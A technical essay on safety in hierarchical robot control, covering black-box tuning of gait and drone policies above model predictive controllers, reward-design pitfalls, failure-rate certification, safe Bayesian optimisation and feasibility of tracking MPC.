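Weighted maximum likelihood does use the size of the score. Song and Scaramuzza (2020), in *Learning High-Level Policies for Model Predictive Control*, applied it to a simulated drone that had to fly through a swinging gate. The high level chose a single number $z$, the time of the crossing, and an MPC planned the flight. In each round the algorithm draws candidates $z_i$ from a normal distribution, scores the resulting plans, and computes

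$$v_i=e^{\beta R_i},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i v_i z_i}{\sum_i v_i}.$$

The new variance is a similar weighted average of the squared distances from $\mu$. Together, these updates give the normal distribution that makes the high-scoring candidates most likely. Suppose crossing times of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds score −1, −0.2 and −0.8. With $\beta=3$, their weights are about 0.05, 0.55 and 0.09, and the new mean is 1.21 seconds. In the drone experiment, the search used the same $\beta$ with 30 candidates per round and settled after about six rounds, or 180 MPC solutions.

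### When a larger penalty makes no difference

Both algorithms can ignore a rare danger no matter how large the penalty is. The robot in the earlier example scores 10 for a fast trip and 9 for a slow one, loses $\lambda$ if it goes fast on ice, and meets ice in 1% of starts. Suppose CMA-ES tests 32 candidates per round, each on one random trip, and most of them go fast on dry ground.

About 72% of rounds contain no ice. In the others, a candidate that starts on ice scores 9 if it slows down and $10-\lambda$ if it crashes. Either way it ranks below the candidates that went fast on dry ground, so it misses the best half. The mean therefore moves towards candidates whose behaviour on ice wasn't tested in that round, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

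A controller without ice detection needs to go slowly everywhere once $\lambda$ exceeds 100. CMA-ES won't find that policy from single trips either. Weighted maximum likelihood also won't find it, because it maximises the average of $e^{\beta R}$, and a crash can't contribute less than zero to that average. Going fast everywhere yields at least $0.99\,e^{10\beta}$ and going slowly yields $e^{9\beta}$, so the fast policy scores higher for every $\lambda$ as long as $\beta$ is above about 0.01.

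The only guarantee a fixed penalty could provide is a ceiling on expected cost, and it applies to a policy that maximises the *average* penalised score. These algorithms maximise something else when each score comes from a single random trial, which undermines the guarantee. The designer can fix this by scoring each candidate on many trips, but each candidate needs about 300 trips for 95% of the scores to include any ice. Testing every candidate on the same list of starts, including an icy one, takes far fewer trips, but the designer must know that ice is a danger.

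If the trials contain no randomness, a single trial gives the exact score. Even an exact score leaves out a great deal, as a real system shows.

### A gait policy above an MPC

Researchers have long tuned walking robots from trial scores. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes early work that adjusted a few free parameters of hand-written gaits directly on the hardware. In *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead tuned a small neural network placed above an MPC on a 15 kg four-legged robot.

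The network issues a five-number command 20 times a second. The stepping frequency $f$, up to 4 Hz, sets how fast each leg cycles. The swing ratio $p_{\text{swing}}$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the cycle that a leg spends in the air. Three phase offsets set the timing of the other legs relative to the front right leg. For example, an offset of zero for the rear left leg makes it step together with the front right leg, as in a trot.

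The low-level controller runs at 500 Hz, so it acts 25 times on each command. Its MPC chooses the ground forces for the legs that the command places on the ground, within friction and force limits, and a simpler controller moves the legs in the air. The MPC's cost penalizes tilting and deviating from the desired speed, but no constraint forbids a fall. A bad gait can leave too few legs on the ground to push with, or none. Yang and colleagues note that the robot can lose its balance on an infeasible gait, such as one that keeps it on a single leg for too long.

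Safety enters the high level's training through the reward and through a rule that ends the episode when the robot falls, meaning that it tilts too far or sinks too low. The reward per step is

$$r=3-1\cdot\left\lVert\frac{\bar v-v}{\bar v}\right\rVert^2-0.37\cdot\text{CoT},$$

where $\bar v$ is the desired velocity and $v$ the actual one. The cost of transport (CoT) is the motor power divided by weight times desired speed. The constant 3 is a survival bonus. There is no separate penalty for falling, so a fall costs the robot only the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

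Yang and colleagues report an average speed term of 0.0083 and a CoT of 0.84 for the final policy, which gives about 2.68 points per step. An episode has 400 steps, or 20 seconds if each step is one command. The table below uses these figures to compare four hypothetical trials, assuming that the near-falls in the second trial don't change speed or energy use.

| Trial | CoT | Falls? | Total score |
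|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and efficient | 0.84 | No | 1,072 |
| Efficient, but close to falling for ten seconds | 0.84 | No | 1,072 |
| Efficient, then falls one second before the end | 0.84 | Yes | 1,019 |
| Steady but less efficient | 1.20 | No | 1,019 |

The tuner receives the same score for the first two trials because a near-fall carries no penalty. It also receives the same score for the last two, although one of them ends with the robot on the ground. The penalty for a fall depends on when it happens rather than on how hard the robot lands. A fall on the last step carries a penalty of 2.7 points, the same as a rise of 0.018 in CoT, and the CoT of the trained policies had a standard deviation of 0.017.

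During a 20-second episode, the simulator computes the robot's tilt and height thousands of times, and the MPC solves about 10,000 optimisation problems, each of which shows how close the planned forces are to the friction limit. CMA-ES reduces all of this to a single score, and then to a rank among 32 candidates.

A designer can restore some of the lost information by changing the score, for instance by subtracting a penalty for the greatest tilt in the episode. The second trial in the table would then score below the first. The score would reflect how bad the worst moment was, but not which state or command led to it. A tuner can also record safety as a separate measurement, as safe versions of Bayesian optimisation do.

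### A survival bonus that rewarded falling

The effect of the bonus depends on the low-level controller. Yang and colleagues also trained a policy without an MPC, which chose motor positions directly using a built-in rhythmic pattern. It used much more energy, especially early in training, and most of its rewards were negative. Continuing an episode therefore usually lowered the total reward, and CMA-ES learned to end episodes early.

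With these weights, the bonus discourages falling only while the CoT is below about $3/0.37\approx 8.1$. Above that level the reward is negative, so the robot gains by falling as soon as possible. Yang and colleagues fixed the problem by cutting the energy weight to 0.037. The failure was obvious because it affected most of training. A controller that crosses the threshold only in a few difficult states, such as on steep ground, would have the same incentive there, but its total score would still look good.

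### One command for many states

The gait policy receives only the desired and actual velocity, so for the same desired speed, it gives the same command whether the robot is moving at 2 m/s with a level body or with a dangerous tilt. No choice of parameters can change this, so neither a better score nor a longer search would help.

Yang and colleagues deliberately left tilt and joint angles out of the high-level policy's inputs because the MPC handles balance. This division of labour is reasonable as long as the MPC can recover under whatever gait the high-level policy has chosen. If the MPC cannot recover, only the high-level policy could choose a safer gait, and it has no information about the tilt.

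The division worked well in practice. The policy learned to walk below about 0.9 m/s, to trot up to 1.8 m/s, and above that to use a "fly-trot" in which all four feet briefly leave the ground. It used less energy than four hand-designed gaits at most speeds. Without further training, it also ran on the real robot on grass, over an 8 cm step, and through sharp acceleration and braking. The braking test is the most informative because the desired speed in training only rose from 0 to 2.5 m/s and then stayed there. But Yang and colleagues don't report the number of trials or falls, so the tests show that the robot can cope with these conditions but not how often it fails.

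### Why did gradient methods do worse?

Yang and colleagues trained the same two-level system with four algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic) are gradient methods that use the reward at every step and learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. ARS (augmented random search) is a simple method related to CMA-ES that estimates a direction of improvement from the scores of random variations. The team also ran PPO and SAC a second time with body motion, motor angles and the phase of each leg as extra inputs.

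| Algorithm | Completed the task? | CoT | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 2.29 | 0.080 |
| PPO, extra inputs | No | 3.60 | 0.15 |
| SAC | No | 2.22 | 0.069 |
| SAC, extra inputs | Yes | 1.19 | 0.030 |
| ARS | Yes | 0.87 | 0.0082 |
| CMA-ES | Yes | 0.84 | 0.0083 |

One proposed explanation for the gap is that the MPC has internal variables that the learner cannot observe, so the next state depends on more than the current observation and command. A value function trained on such observations would then have to give the same estimate to situations with very different outcomes. CMA-ES and ARS don't need a value function because they compare whole episodes. This discards the detail within each episode, but here that detail may have been more misleading than useful.

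The evidence for this is mixed. With extra inputs, SAC succeeded where it had failed before, as the hypothesis would suggest, but PPO still failed. Yang and colleagues also changed several things at once in the comparison, including the network architecture. The gradient methods used two hidden layers of 64 units, while CMA-ES and ARS used one layer of 256, and the paper did not test whether this mattered.

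The covariance matrix $C$ probably contributed little to CMA-ES's success. The network has about 2,000 parameters if each velocity is a single number, so $C$ has about two million distinct entries. Yang and colleagues quote training times for 1.5 million steps, in which CMA-ES completes only about 117 rounds, far too few to learn that many entries. This may be why ARS, which has no such matrix, did almost as well.

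### Crossing times for a drone

A black-box search can also run separately for each state, which avoids some of these losses. *Policy Search for Model Predictive Control with Application to Agile Drone Flight* (Song and Scaramuzza, 2021) extends its method to several moving gates. The high level chooses a crossing time for each gate and a weight for how closely the drone should follow the gate's motion. The MPC needs these values in advance because where the drone should aim depends on when it will reach the gate.

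In the main planning test, a simple policy chose the numbers for three gates based on their starting angles. Over 100 random starts, the planned flight's success rates at the first, second and third gates were 100%, 100% and 94%. With a hand-made rule for the times, the rates were 100%, 0% and 0%. The average distance from the gate's centre was 0.17, 0.21 and 0.30 m.

These figures are limited evidence of safety because a plan could count as a success and still hit the gate. Success meant that the planned path passed within 0.5 m of the gate's centre at the chosen time. The wooden loop that Song and Scaramuzza later used in real flights had a radius of only 0.45 m, and the drone's width reduces the clearance further. At the third gate, 0.45 m is only one standard deviation above the average distance.

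The MPC's only hard constraints were the drone's equations of motion and the limits on its control inputs, so nothing required it to avoid the gate's frame. Distance from the gate was a cost, and the high level's score was also based on distance, with a small bonus for crossing early. If the best plan goes through the frame, the MPC returns it as a valid solution without warning. The score is nearly the same for a path 0.44 m from the centre and one at 0.46 m, although the gate's edge lies between them. Song and Scaramuzza had suggested in 2020 that the score could instead count the collision-free states in a plan. This would measure collision avoidance directly, but the tuner could still trade it against other goals.

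The policy for different starting angles is also influenced least by the most difficult arrangements of gates. Its training weights each sample by $e^{\beta R}$, and these arrangements give a low $R$ even when the crossing times are the best possible.

For flight with continual replanning, Song and Scaramuzza ran a separate search in each of 40,000 simulated states and trained a neural network to reproduce the best crossing times. Because each search belongs to one known state, a bad score can be traced to the state that produced it. Training the network loses some of this information because it minimises the average squared error, and a large error in a rare state barely affects that average.

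They tested this network on five gates in simulation, with 20 trials for each combination of gate spacing and starting speed. In most of the failures they discuss, the drone started fast, the gates were close together, and it could not brake in time. They reported each combination separately, which makes this pattern visible. A single success rate would have hidden it, and a tuner given only the overall average would have had no basis for treating those starts differently.

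### What changes when the learner sees inside the trial

Despite the 2021 comparison, a learner above an MPC does not have to rely on whole-trial scores. Ha and colleagues list gradient methods such as PPO as the most common choice for legged robots in general. In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (March 2026), Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues trained a high-level policy with SAC while an MPC ran in the loop, on robots of 50 to 120 kg. The policy sets the desired motion of the body and decides separately for each foot when to take a step. On their heaviest robot, Centauro, the policy runs at 4 Hz and the MPC at 20 Hz.

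This policy receives up to 250 numbers, including joint positions, the contact forces that the MPC predicts and the steps it has already scheduled. One input is a "health" index for the MPC,

$$\delta_{\text{MPC}}\ \propto\ \ell+\kappa\lVert h\rVert_1,$$

where $\ell$ is the total cost of the latest plan, $h$ is the amount by which it violates its constraints and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. The index is near zero when the plan is sound and grows when the solver is in trouble. A training episode ends if the robot capsizes or if the index passes a threshold. The learner can therefore connect a particular command with the difficulty it caused, often before the robot falls, which is exactly the information that a whole-trial score leaves out.

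Training took 4 to 10 million steps, and the policies worked on the real Centauro without further training. It is unclear which change led to these results, because Patrizi and colleagues also used different robots, rewards and inputs, and did not repeat the training without the health index or with CMA-ES.

A learner that uses every step can generally estimate $Q_c(o,g)$, the expected future cost of sending command $g$ when it observes $o$. It can then raise its cost estimate for a fast gait at one speed without changing the estimates at other speeds. Black-box tuning loses this ability. But $Q_c$ is still an average over everything that $o$ omits. If a gait is dangerous only when the body is tilted, and the body is tilted in 1% of the moments when the learner observes $o$, the learner estimates a 1% risk and may well accept it. A step-by-step learner that observed only Yang's two velocities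 would also have this problem.

Other losses affect any learner that treats the low level as part of its environment. Patrizi and colleagues say that their problem is only partially observable in practice, because passing the MPC's full state to the learner would be impractical. The learner also has no proof of how the MPC will respond to a new command, only experience of how it responded to earlier ones. That experience comes from one version of the MPC, and changing the MPC changes the learner's environment. Patrizi and colleagues trained each policy for a specific robot and MPC, and leave policies that transfer between controllers to future work.

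Even the health index is a limited safety signal. The MPC enforces friction and joint-speed limits through quadratic barriers, steep penalties that generally allow small violations. For the real robot, Patrizi and colleagues used policies trained with an MPC that starts each plan from its own previous prediction instead of the measured state. In that mode the index describes the plan, and it could stay low while the robot drifts away from the plan. Centauro may also take nearly half a second to start a step in response to a push, because a new command comes every 0.25 seconds and a new step can begin only about 0.2 seconds into the plan. Patrizi and colleagues have not yet systematically tested strong, lasting disturbances.

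### What clean trials can certify

Without a proof, a designer can still measure how often the finished controller fails. If it fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean trials, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence every $p$ that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The limit is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

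because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$. A hundred clean trials, like those at the drone's first two gates, bound the failure rate at about 3%. The six failures at the third gate give a bound of about 12%. Song and Scaramuzza also show four successful flights of the real drone, and four clean flights on their own would only bound the failure rate at 53%.

To show that a controller fails at most once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. This is practical in simulation, where it would take about 16 hours at the speed of Yang's training (about 3,750 episodes in two hours on 32 processor cores), but the result would apply only to the simulated robot. On the real robot, 30,000 runs of 20 seconds each would take a week of continuous walking without a fall.

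The controller also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 completes 30,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate has to be about one in 285,000.

The trials must be new, because tuning selects for good luck as well as good parameters. Suppose each of 32 candidates fails in 20% of trials, and the tuner runs 20 trials of each and picks one that never failed. A given candidate has about a 1% chance of passing all 20 trials, but there is about a 31% chance that at least one of the 32 will. The formula would then wrongly put the chosen candidate's failure rate below 15%. Steps within an episode don't count as separate trials, since a robot that is stable at one moment will probably be stable a twentieth of a second later.

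The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 1% of starts are icy, 30,000 trials include about 300 on ice, and a test with no failures bounds the failure rate on ice at 1%. If only one start in 10,000 is icy, the test includes about three on ice, and the bound rises to 63%.

A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. If no other failure occurs, the tester can still certify the original target by continuing to about 47,000 trials. But if the designer changes the controller to fix the fault, the count has to restart from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different controller.

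## Can the tuning itself be kept safe?

Tuning can be kept safe if the controller has only a few parameters, the designer already knows one safe setting, and the system meets some assumptions that are hard to check. Safe Bayesian optimisation aims to keep every trial safe, including the early ones. It starts from the known setting and tries another only when earlier measurements suggest the new setting is safe. It records safety separately from performance, so a good score cannot make up for an unsafe trial.

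### How SafeOpt chooses its trials

Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt, in 2015. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to safety measures separate from performance. Let $f(\theta)$ be the performance of a parameter setting $\theta$ and $g(\theta)$ a safety measure, shifted so that $g(\theta)\ge 0$ means safe. For a robot near an obstacle, $g$ could be the smallest distance to the obstacle during a trial, minus the required clearance. This measure is strict because it becomes negative if the robot breaches the clearance even once.

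Both functions are unknown, so the algorithm models each with a Gaussian process. This statistical model assumes that similar settings give similar results. For any setting it supplies an estimate $\mu_n(\theta)$ and a standard deviation $s_n(\theta)$, which is small near the settings already tried and grows with distance from them. The designer controls how fast it grows by choosing a kernel, a formula for how strongly the results of two settings are correlated. In the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues used in practice, each round has four steps:

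1. For every candidate setting, compute a lower bound on safety, $\mu_n(\theta)-b_n s_n(\theta)$.
2. Keep the candidates whose lower bound is at least zero.
3. Among these, find the ones that might perform best or might reveal further safe settings, and try the one with the most uncertain result.
4. Add the new measurements to the model.

The width $b_n$ determines how cautious the search is. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting tried during the whole run satisfies $g(\theta)\ge0$ if

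$$b_n=B+4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level of the measurements, and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided. $B$ is an upper bound on the unknown functions' norm, which measures how large and irregular they are relative to the kernel. The proof also requires a safe starting setting. Under some further conditions, the original algorithm comes close to the best setting it can reach through a chain of safe ones, but it may never find a better setting beyond an unsafe gap.

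The theorem concerns the noise-free value $g(\theta)$. If the noise comes from a sensor, this is the value the designer wants. But if the noise comes from gusts of wind or uneven ground, $g(\theta)$ is an average over trials, and a setting that counts as safe can still produce an unsafe trial.

### One step on a walking robot

Suppose a designer wants to tune the top speed that a high-level controller may command, and the candidates are 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.5 m/s. The robot's body must not tilt by more than 20°, so $g$ is 20 minus the largest tilt in the trial, in degrees. The designer knows that 1.0 m/s is safe. In a trial at that speed, the largest tilt is 12°, so $g=8$.

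Before any trial, the model has an estimate of 0° and a standard deviation of 5° everywhere. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5° and $b_n$ is 2. With one measurement, the model is

$$\rho=e^{-(\theta-1)^2/(2\times0.5^2)},\qquad \mu=\frac{25\rho}{25.25}\times 8,\qquad s^2=25-\frac{(25\rho)^2}{25.25}.$$

At 1.3 m/s, $\rho$ is 0.835, the estimate is 6.6° and the standard deviation is 2.8°. The lower bound is therefore about 1.1°, so the algorithm is allowed to try this speed. It is not allowed to try 1.4 m/s, where the lower bound is −1.2°. Of the permitted speeds, 1.3 m/s has the most uncertain estimate. Suppose the robot tilts by up to 15° at that speed, so $g=5$. This second measurement changes the bounds as follows.

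| Speed | Estimate after one trial | Lower bound | Estimate after two trials | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m/s | 6.6° | 1.1° | 5.1° | 4.1° |
| 1.4 m/s | 5.8° | −1.2° | 3.8° | 2.2° |
| 1.5 m/s | 4.8° | −3.2° | 2.7° | −0.1° |

The estimates fell because the robot tilted more than the model predicted, but the uncertainty fell by more. The algorithm may now try 1.4 m/s, but not yet 1.5.

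### A bound that users cannot check

The proof needs a value for $B$. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), there is currently no way to derive one from what engineers normally know. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm replaced the proven width with a rule of thumb, usually $b_n=2$, and so lost the guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used 2 in their experiments. The formula can give a width of 2 only if $B$ is below 2.

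The walking robot shows why trials cannot determine $B$. If we ignore noise, the smallest-norm function that fits both measurements has a norm of about 1.7. But suppose the robot starts to stumble at 1.4 m/s and tilts by 23°, so that $g=-3$. Any function that passes through all three points has a norm of at least 13. Both functions fit the first two trials equally well, so the designer cannot tell from those trials whether $B$ should be 2 or 13. With $b_n=2$, the algorithm classifies 1.4 m/s as safe and the robot exceeds its limit, whereas with $B=13$ it would not have tried any faster speed after the first trial.

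Fiedler and colleagues tested this in numerical experiments. The true function often fell outside the supposed confidence range when they used rules of thumb, even in fairly easy problems. A version of SafeOpt with a valid norm bound stayed safe and performed well, but an invalid bound led to significant safety violations.

The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, September 2026) cites a hardware study on a race car that reported safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings. Re-estimating these settings during tuning is also risky, because the safety bounds then depend on the data the search happens to have collected. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the settings in advance for this reason.

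Stenger and colleagues accept that rules of thumb often invalidate the guarantee, but argue that these rules can still make the search usefully cautious. That seems fair, although a constant width roughly limits the risk per trial and not the risk over a whole run. A normally distributed value has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below its mean. If each trial independently had that chance of a violation, a run of 100 trials would have a 90% chance of at least one.

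### Assuming only a maximum slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method called Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, which doesn't need $B$. It assumes instead that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the parameters (a Lipschitz constant) and that no measurement is wrong by more than $E$. If a trial of a safe setting $\theta$ gives the measurement $y$, the algorithm may try any $\theta'$ for which

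$$y-E-L\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert\ \ge\ 0.$$

The true value $g(\theta)$ is at least $y-E$, and moving to $\theta'$ can reduce it by at most $L\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, so $g(\theta')$ cannot be negative. If the assumptions hold, safety is certain, not just probable. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among the permitted settings, so a poor kernel slows the search without making it unsafe.

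If $L=20$° per m/s and $E=1$° for the walking robot, the first trial permits speeds up to 1.35 m/s, because $(8-1)/20=0.35$. The trial at 1.3 m/s raises this limit to 1.5 m/s.

$L$ is easier to justify than $B$ in one respect. With the kernel in this example, a norm of at most $B$ implies a slope of at most $10B$, so any argument that justifies $B=2$ also justifies $L=20$, but not the other way around. $L$ also has a physical meaning. $L=20$ means that an extra 0.1 m/s adds at most 2° of tilt, and an engineer can look for violations of that limit in a simulator.

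But trials cannot confirm $L$ either. If the robot stumbles at 1.4 m/s, $g$ falls by 8° between 1.3 and 1.4 m/s, a slope of 80. The first two trials do not reveal this drop, and with $L=20$ the method would also try 1.4 m/s. With $L=80$, the first trial would only permit speeds up to about 1.09 m/s, so the search could not reach the next candidate.

Some high-level controllers have no finite $L$. If a tuned threshold decides when a robot changes from a walk to a trot, a tiny change in the threshold may make the robot switch at a bad moment and fall, so the largest tilt jumps instead of changing gradually. SafeOpt has the same problem because its usual kernels also assume a continuous function.

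Choosing $L$ still requires judgement. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended the method to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. They estimated $L$ for their simulations from a grid of points and domain knowledge. A grid can miss a steep section between its points, and a simulator may differ from the car. For the constraint on yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis), they used $L=3$ in simulation but 1.5 on the car, citing expert knowledge and lessons from the simulations. Stenger and colleagues likewise say that finding a valid upper bound is not trivial. The Lipschitz assumption is still better, because engineers can at least discuss whether a proposed value is realistic.

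### Results on a drone, a car and a motor

| System | Parameters | Trials | Improvement | Threshold violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, one-metre move | 2 | 30 | Faster, smoother response | None |
| Car, first test | 1 | 15 | 70% | None |
| Car, second test | 3 | 13 | About 28% | None |
| Electric motor | 6 | 500 (five runs) | Score from 11.7 to 28.8 in the best case | 39 |

The drone is a small two-level system. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a controller that sends desired tilt angles to a closed onboard controller, for which they had no model. In the test in the table, safety meant that performance must not fall far below its starting level. They then applied the same idea to a more complex controller and measured performance by position error. Aggressive settings moved the drone quickly and scored well, but amplified sensor noise, and the drone crashed. When they added a limit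 of 0.5 rad/s on its rotation speed, the search stopped before it violated a constraint. The guarantee covers only the quantities that the designer chooses to measure.

Menn and colleagues tuned their controller on an Opel Astra that drove laps of a closed track at up to about 55 km/h. The car had to stay within 2 m of its planned path, and its yaw rate had to stay below 0.2 rad/s after a simulated sideways displacement of 1 m. With the noise bound of 0.1 rad/s and $L=3$ used in the simulation study, even a trial with no yaw would permit changing a parameter by only $(0.2-0.1)/3$, or about 3%, of its range.

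The 28 laps on the car are a promising result, but communication faults corrupted some of the measurements during the test. Menn and colleagues consider the method robust to these errors because nothing went wrong, but the proof covers corrupted values only if their error doesn't exceed $E$. In simulations with 100 runs per experiment, neither their method nor Berkenkamp's version of SafeOpt violated a constraint, so the results don't show that the Lipschitz method is safer in practice. Its advantage is that an engineer can interpret the assumptions behind its guarantee.

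The motor results are less reassuring. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tuned a speed controller together with the two current controllers below it. The method models safety as a sum of functions that each depend on one or a few parameters. It cut the overshoot from 11.8 to 1.0 rad/s and found a controller that scored higher than any found by the five other methods tested.

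The 39 violations mostly concerned soft thresholds, such as a minimum performance, and Wang and colleagues report no violation of the hard limit on the control signal's energy. But the algorithm uses the same kind of confidence bound for both. Either the bounds were wrong several times per run, or variation between trials pushed some measurements below a threshold that the setting met on average. The same method had no violations on artificial test functions, which suggests that safety in simulation may not carry over to hardware. For critical systems, Wang and colleagues recommend adding physical interlocks, emergency shutdown or a safety filter.

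Constrained Bayesian optimisation uses similar models but allows violations during tuning and only requires the final setting to be acceptable. A common version multiplies each candidate's expected improvement by its probability of meeting the constraints. Stenger and colleagues cite Khosravi and colleagues (2023), who tuned the nested controllers of a CNC (computer-controlled) machine this way. Allowing violations is suitable if a bad trial only wastes material, but not if it could wreck the machine.

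### Why a gait network has too many parameters

The gait network that CMA-ES tuned for a four-legged robot has two inputs, 256 hidden units and five outputs, which gives it about 2,050 parameters. Safe Bayesian optimisation has not been used on anything close to this size. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation, safe or not, to tune controllers on hardware, and the vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters. Wang and colleagues designed their method for roughly 6 to 20 parameters.

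The main obstacle is that a trial gives information only about nearby settings, and the number of neighbourhoods multiplies with every added parameter. Wang and colleagues give a number of trials that is enough to map the safe region in the simplest form of their model, calculated as a product with one factor per parameter. If every factor were only 2, this number would be 64 for six parameters, about a million for twenty, and more than 600 digits long for 2,050. A search may find a good setting in far fewer trials, but it cannot rely on having explored the safe region thoroughly.

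Each step takes little computation when the search follows one line at a time, but the whole search may take hundreds or thousands of trials. On the motor, three methods of this kind raised the score from 11.7 to at most 14.7 in runs of 100 trials.

A more practical approach is to tune fewer parameters. Stenger and colleagues describe work that used simulation results to reduce a search from 50 parameters to 2. For a gait network, a designer could train all the weights in simulation and then tune only two or three parameters on the real robot, such as a cap on the stepping frequency. The guarantee would cover those parameters with the network held fixed, and the designer would still need one combination known to be safe on the real robot.

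### A safe setting can still send an unsafe command

Safe tuning certifies a parameter setting over whole trials that start in the kinds of conditions used in the tests. It doesn't certify each command in each state. Suppose 1% of the walking robot's trials start on ice and, at a certain top speed, $g$ is 8° on dry ground and −20° on ice. The average of $g$ is $0.99\times8-0.01\times20=7.72$, so this speed counts as safe under SafeOpt's theorem, even though the robot exceeds its limit in every icy trial. If all the trials start on dry ground, the measurements contain no information about ice.

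The Lipschitz method, by contrast, requires $E$ to cover the largest deviation from the average, which is almost 28° here. With such a large $E$, a measurement of 8° would not permit any new setting. But the designer would only choose this value after realising that ice was possible.

Contextual variants solve part of the problem by adding the operating conditions to the model. The safety measure becomes $g(\theta,z)$, where $z$ might be the type of ground, and the algorithm looks for settings that are safe for the current $z$. Measurements in one context also provide information about similar ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee holds jointly for all the contexts in a run, provided at least one setting is already known to be safe in each. If a context has no known safe setting, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

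They tested this on the drone, using its target speed around a circle as the context. Starting from data at 1 m/s, they raised the speed to 1.8 m/s while staying within the constraints. The best settings became less aggressive as the speed increased, so a single setting for all speeds would have been a poor compromise. Stenger and colleagues list two later studies that combined contexts with safe exploration. One, by Widmer and colleagues (2023), tuned an MPC for a legged robot, a setup close to the systems discussed here.

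A context has to be known before the trial starts and stay roughly constant throughout it. Ice can therefore be a context if the robot can detect it at the start, but a dangerous tilt that develops halfway through a trial cannot. A designer could shorten the trial to a single command and use the robot's state at that moment as the context. The measurement would then show whether the robot stayed within its limits until the next command, but not whether it could still recover from the state it ended up in.

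## How can a learned command break a constraint the low-level controller was built to keep?

A learned command can break the constraint by violating a condition that the low-level controller's safety proof depends on. For example, the proof may assume that the target stays still, or that a leg can push whenever the robot needs it to. Human operators and hand-written planners often satisfy these conditions even when nobody has written them down. A high-level controller trained on reward learns to satisfy them only if violating them lowers its reward, and it can violate them with commands within the range the designer allowed.

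### When the target jumps

The standard argument for recursive feasibility reuses the previous plan, so it requires that plan's endpoint to remain acceptable. When a model predictive controller (MPC) tracks a command, its plans usually have to end at or near the commanded target. If the high level moves the target, the old plan no longer meets this requirement, and there may be no new plan that does.

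Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues (2024), in *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. The state has two parts that behave roughly like a position $p$ and a speed $v$:

$$p^+=p+v+0.5\,u_2,\qquad v^+=v+u_1+0.5\,u_2 .$$

The position $p$ and velocity $v$ must stay between −5 and 5, and both inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The MPC plans three steps ahead, and each plan must end exactly at the target. The system starts at $p=0.6$ and $v=2.3$, and a valid plan exists for the initial target of $(4.9,\,0.245)$. Then the target changes to $(-4.9,\,0.2)$. Even with both inputs held at their lower limit of −0.5, the next three positions are 2.65, 3.95 and 4.5. No three-step plan can reach −4.9, so the MPC has no solution.

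The system was still safe, since full braking would bring it to 4.5 with a speed of 0.05, and it could stay there indefinitely. But an MPC without a solution supplies no input, so the system needs a backup controller. If it receives zero input for one step, it moves to 2.9 with its speed unchanged. After that, even full braking takes it to 4.95, 6.25 and then 6.8, so one change of target and one step of zero input are enough to make crossing the limit of 5 unavoidable.

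Limon and colleagues address this by letting the MPC choose an artificial target. Each plan must end at this target, which can be any point where the system can rest within its limits, and the cost function penalises the distance between the artificial and commanded targets. In the example, the MPC can first keep the old target as its artificial one, then move it step by step towards the new command.

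The commanded target now appears only in the cost, so it cannot remove a solution. In *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*, Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024) state the theorem for linear systems that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step for *any* commanded target, even one the system can never reach. They also describe versions for nonlinear systems and for bounded disturbances. *Model Predictive Control for Tracking Bounded References With Arbitrary Dynamics* (2025) extends the idea to targets that keep moving arbitrarily within known bounds, which suits a learned high-level controller that often changes its command.

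This is a strong result, and low-level controllers that can override a commanded target deserve wider use in hierarchical systems. However, the result covers only the high level's choice of target. Suppose the high level can also choose how far ahead the MPC looks, and it shortens the horizon from three steps to two. After two steps of full braking, the speed in the example is still 0.8, but the system can only settle at speeds of up to 0.25. No artificial target is within reach, so the MPC's optimization problem has no solution, whatever the command.

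### What softened constraints allow

Many practical controllers avoid the problem of missing solutions by softening their constraints. Instead of requiring $p\le 5$, the MPC adds a penalty such as

$$\beta\,\max(p-5,\;0)$$

to its cost. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes the purpose: disturbances and model errors can leave a hard-constrained problem without a solution, whereas the softened problem always has one, so the controller can always compute an input.

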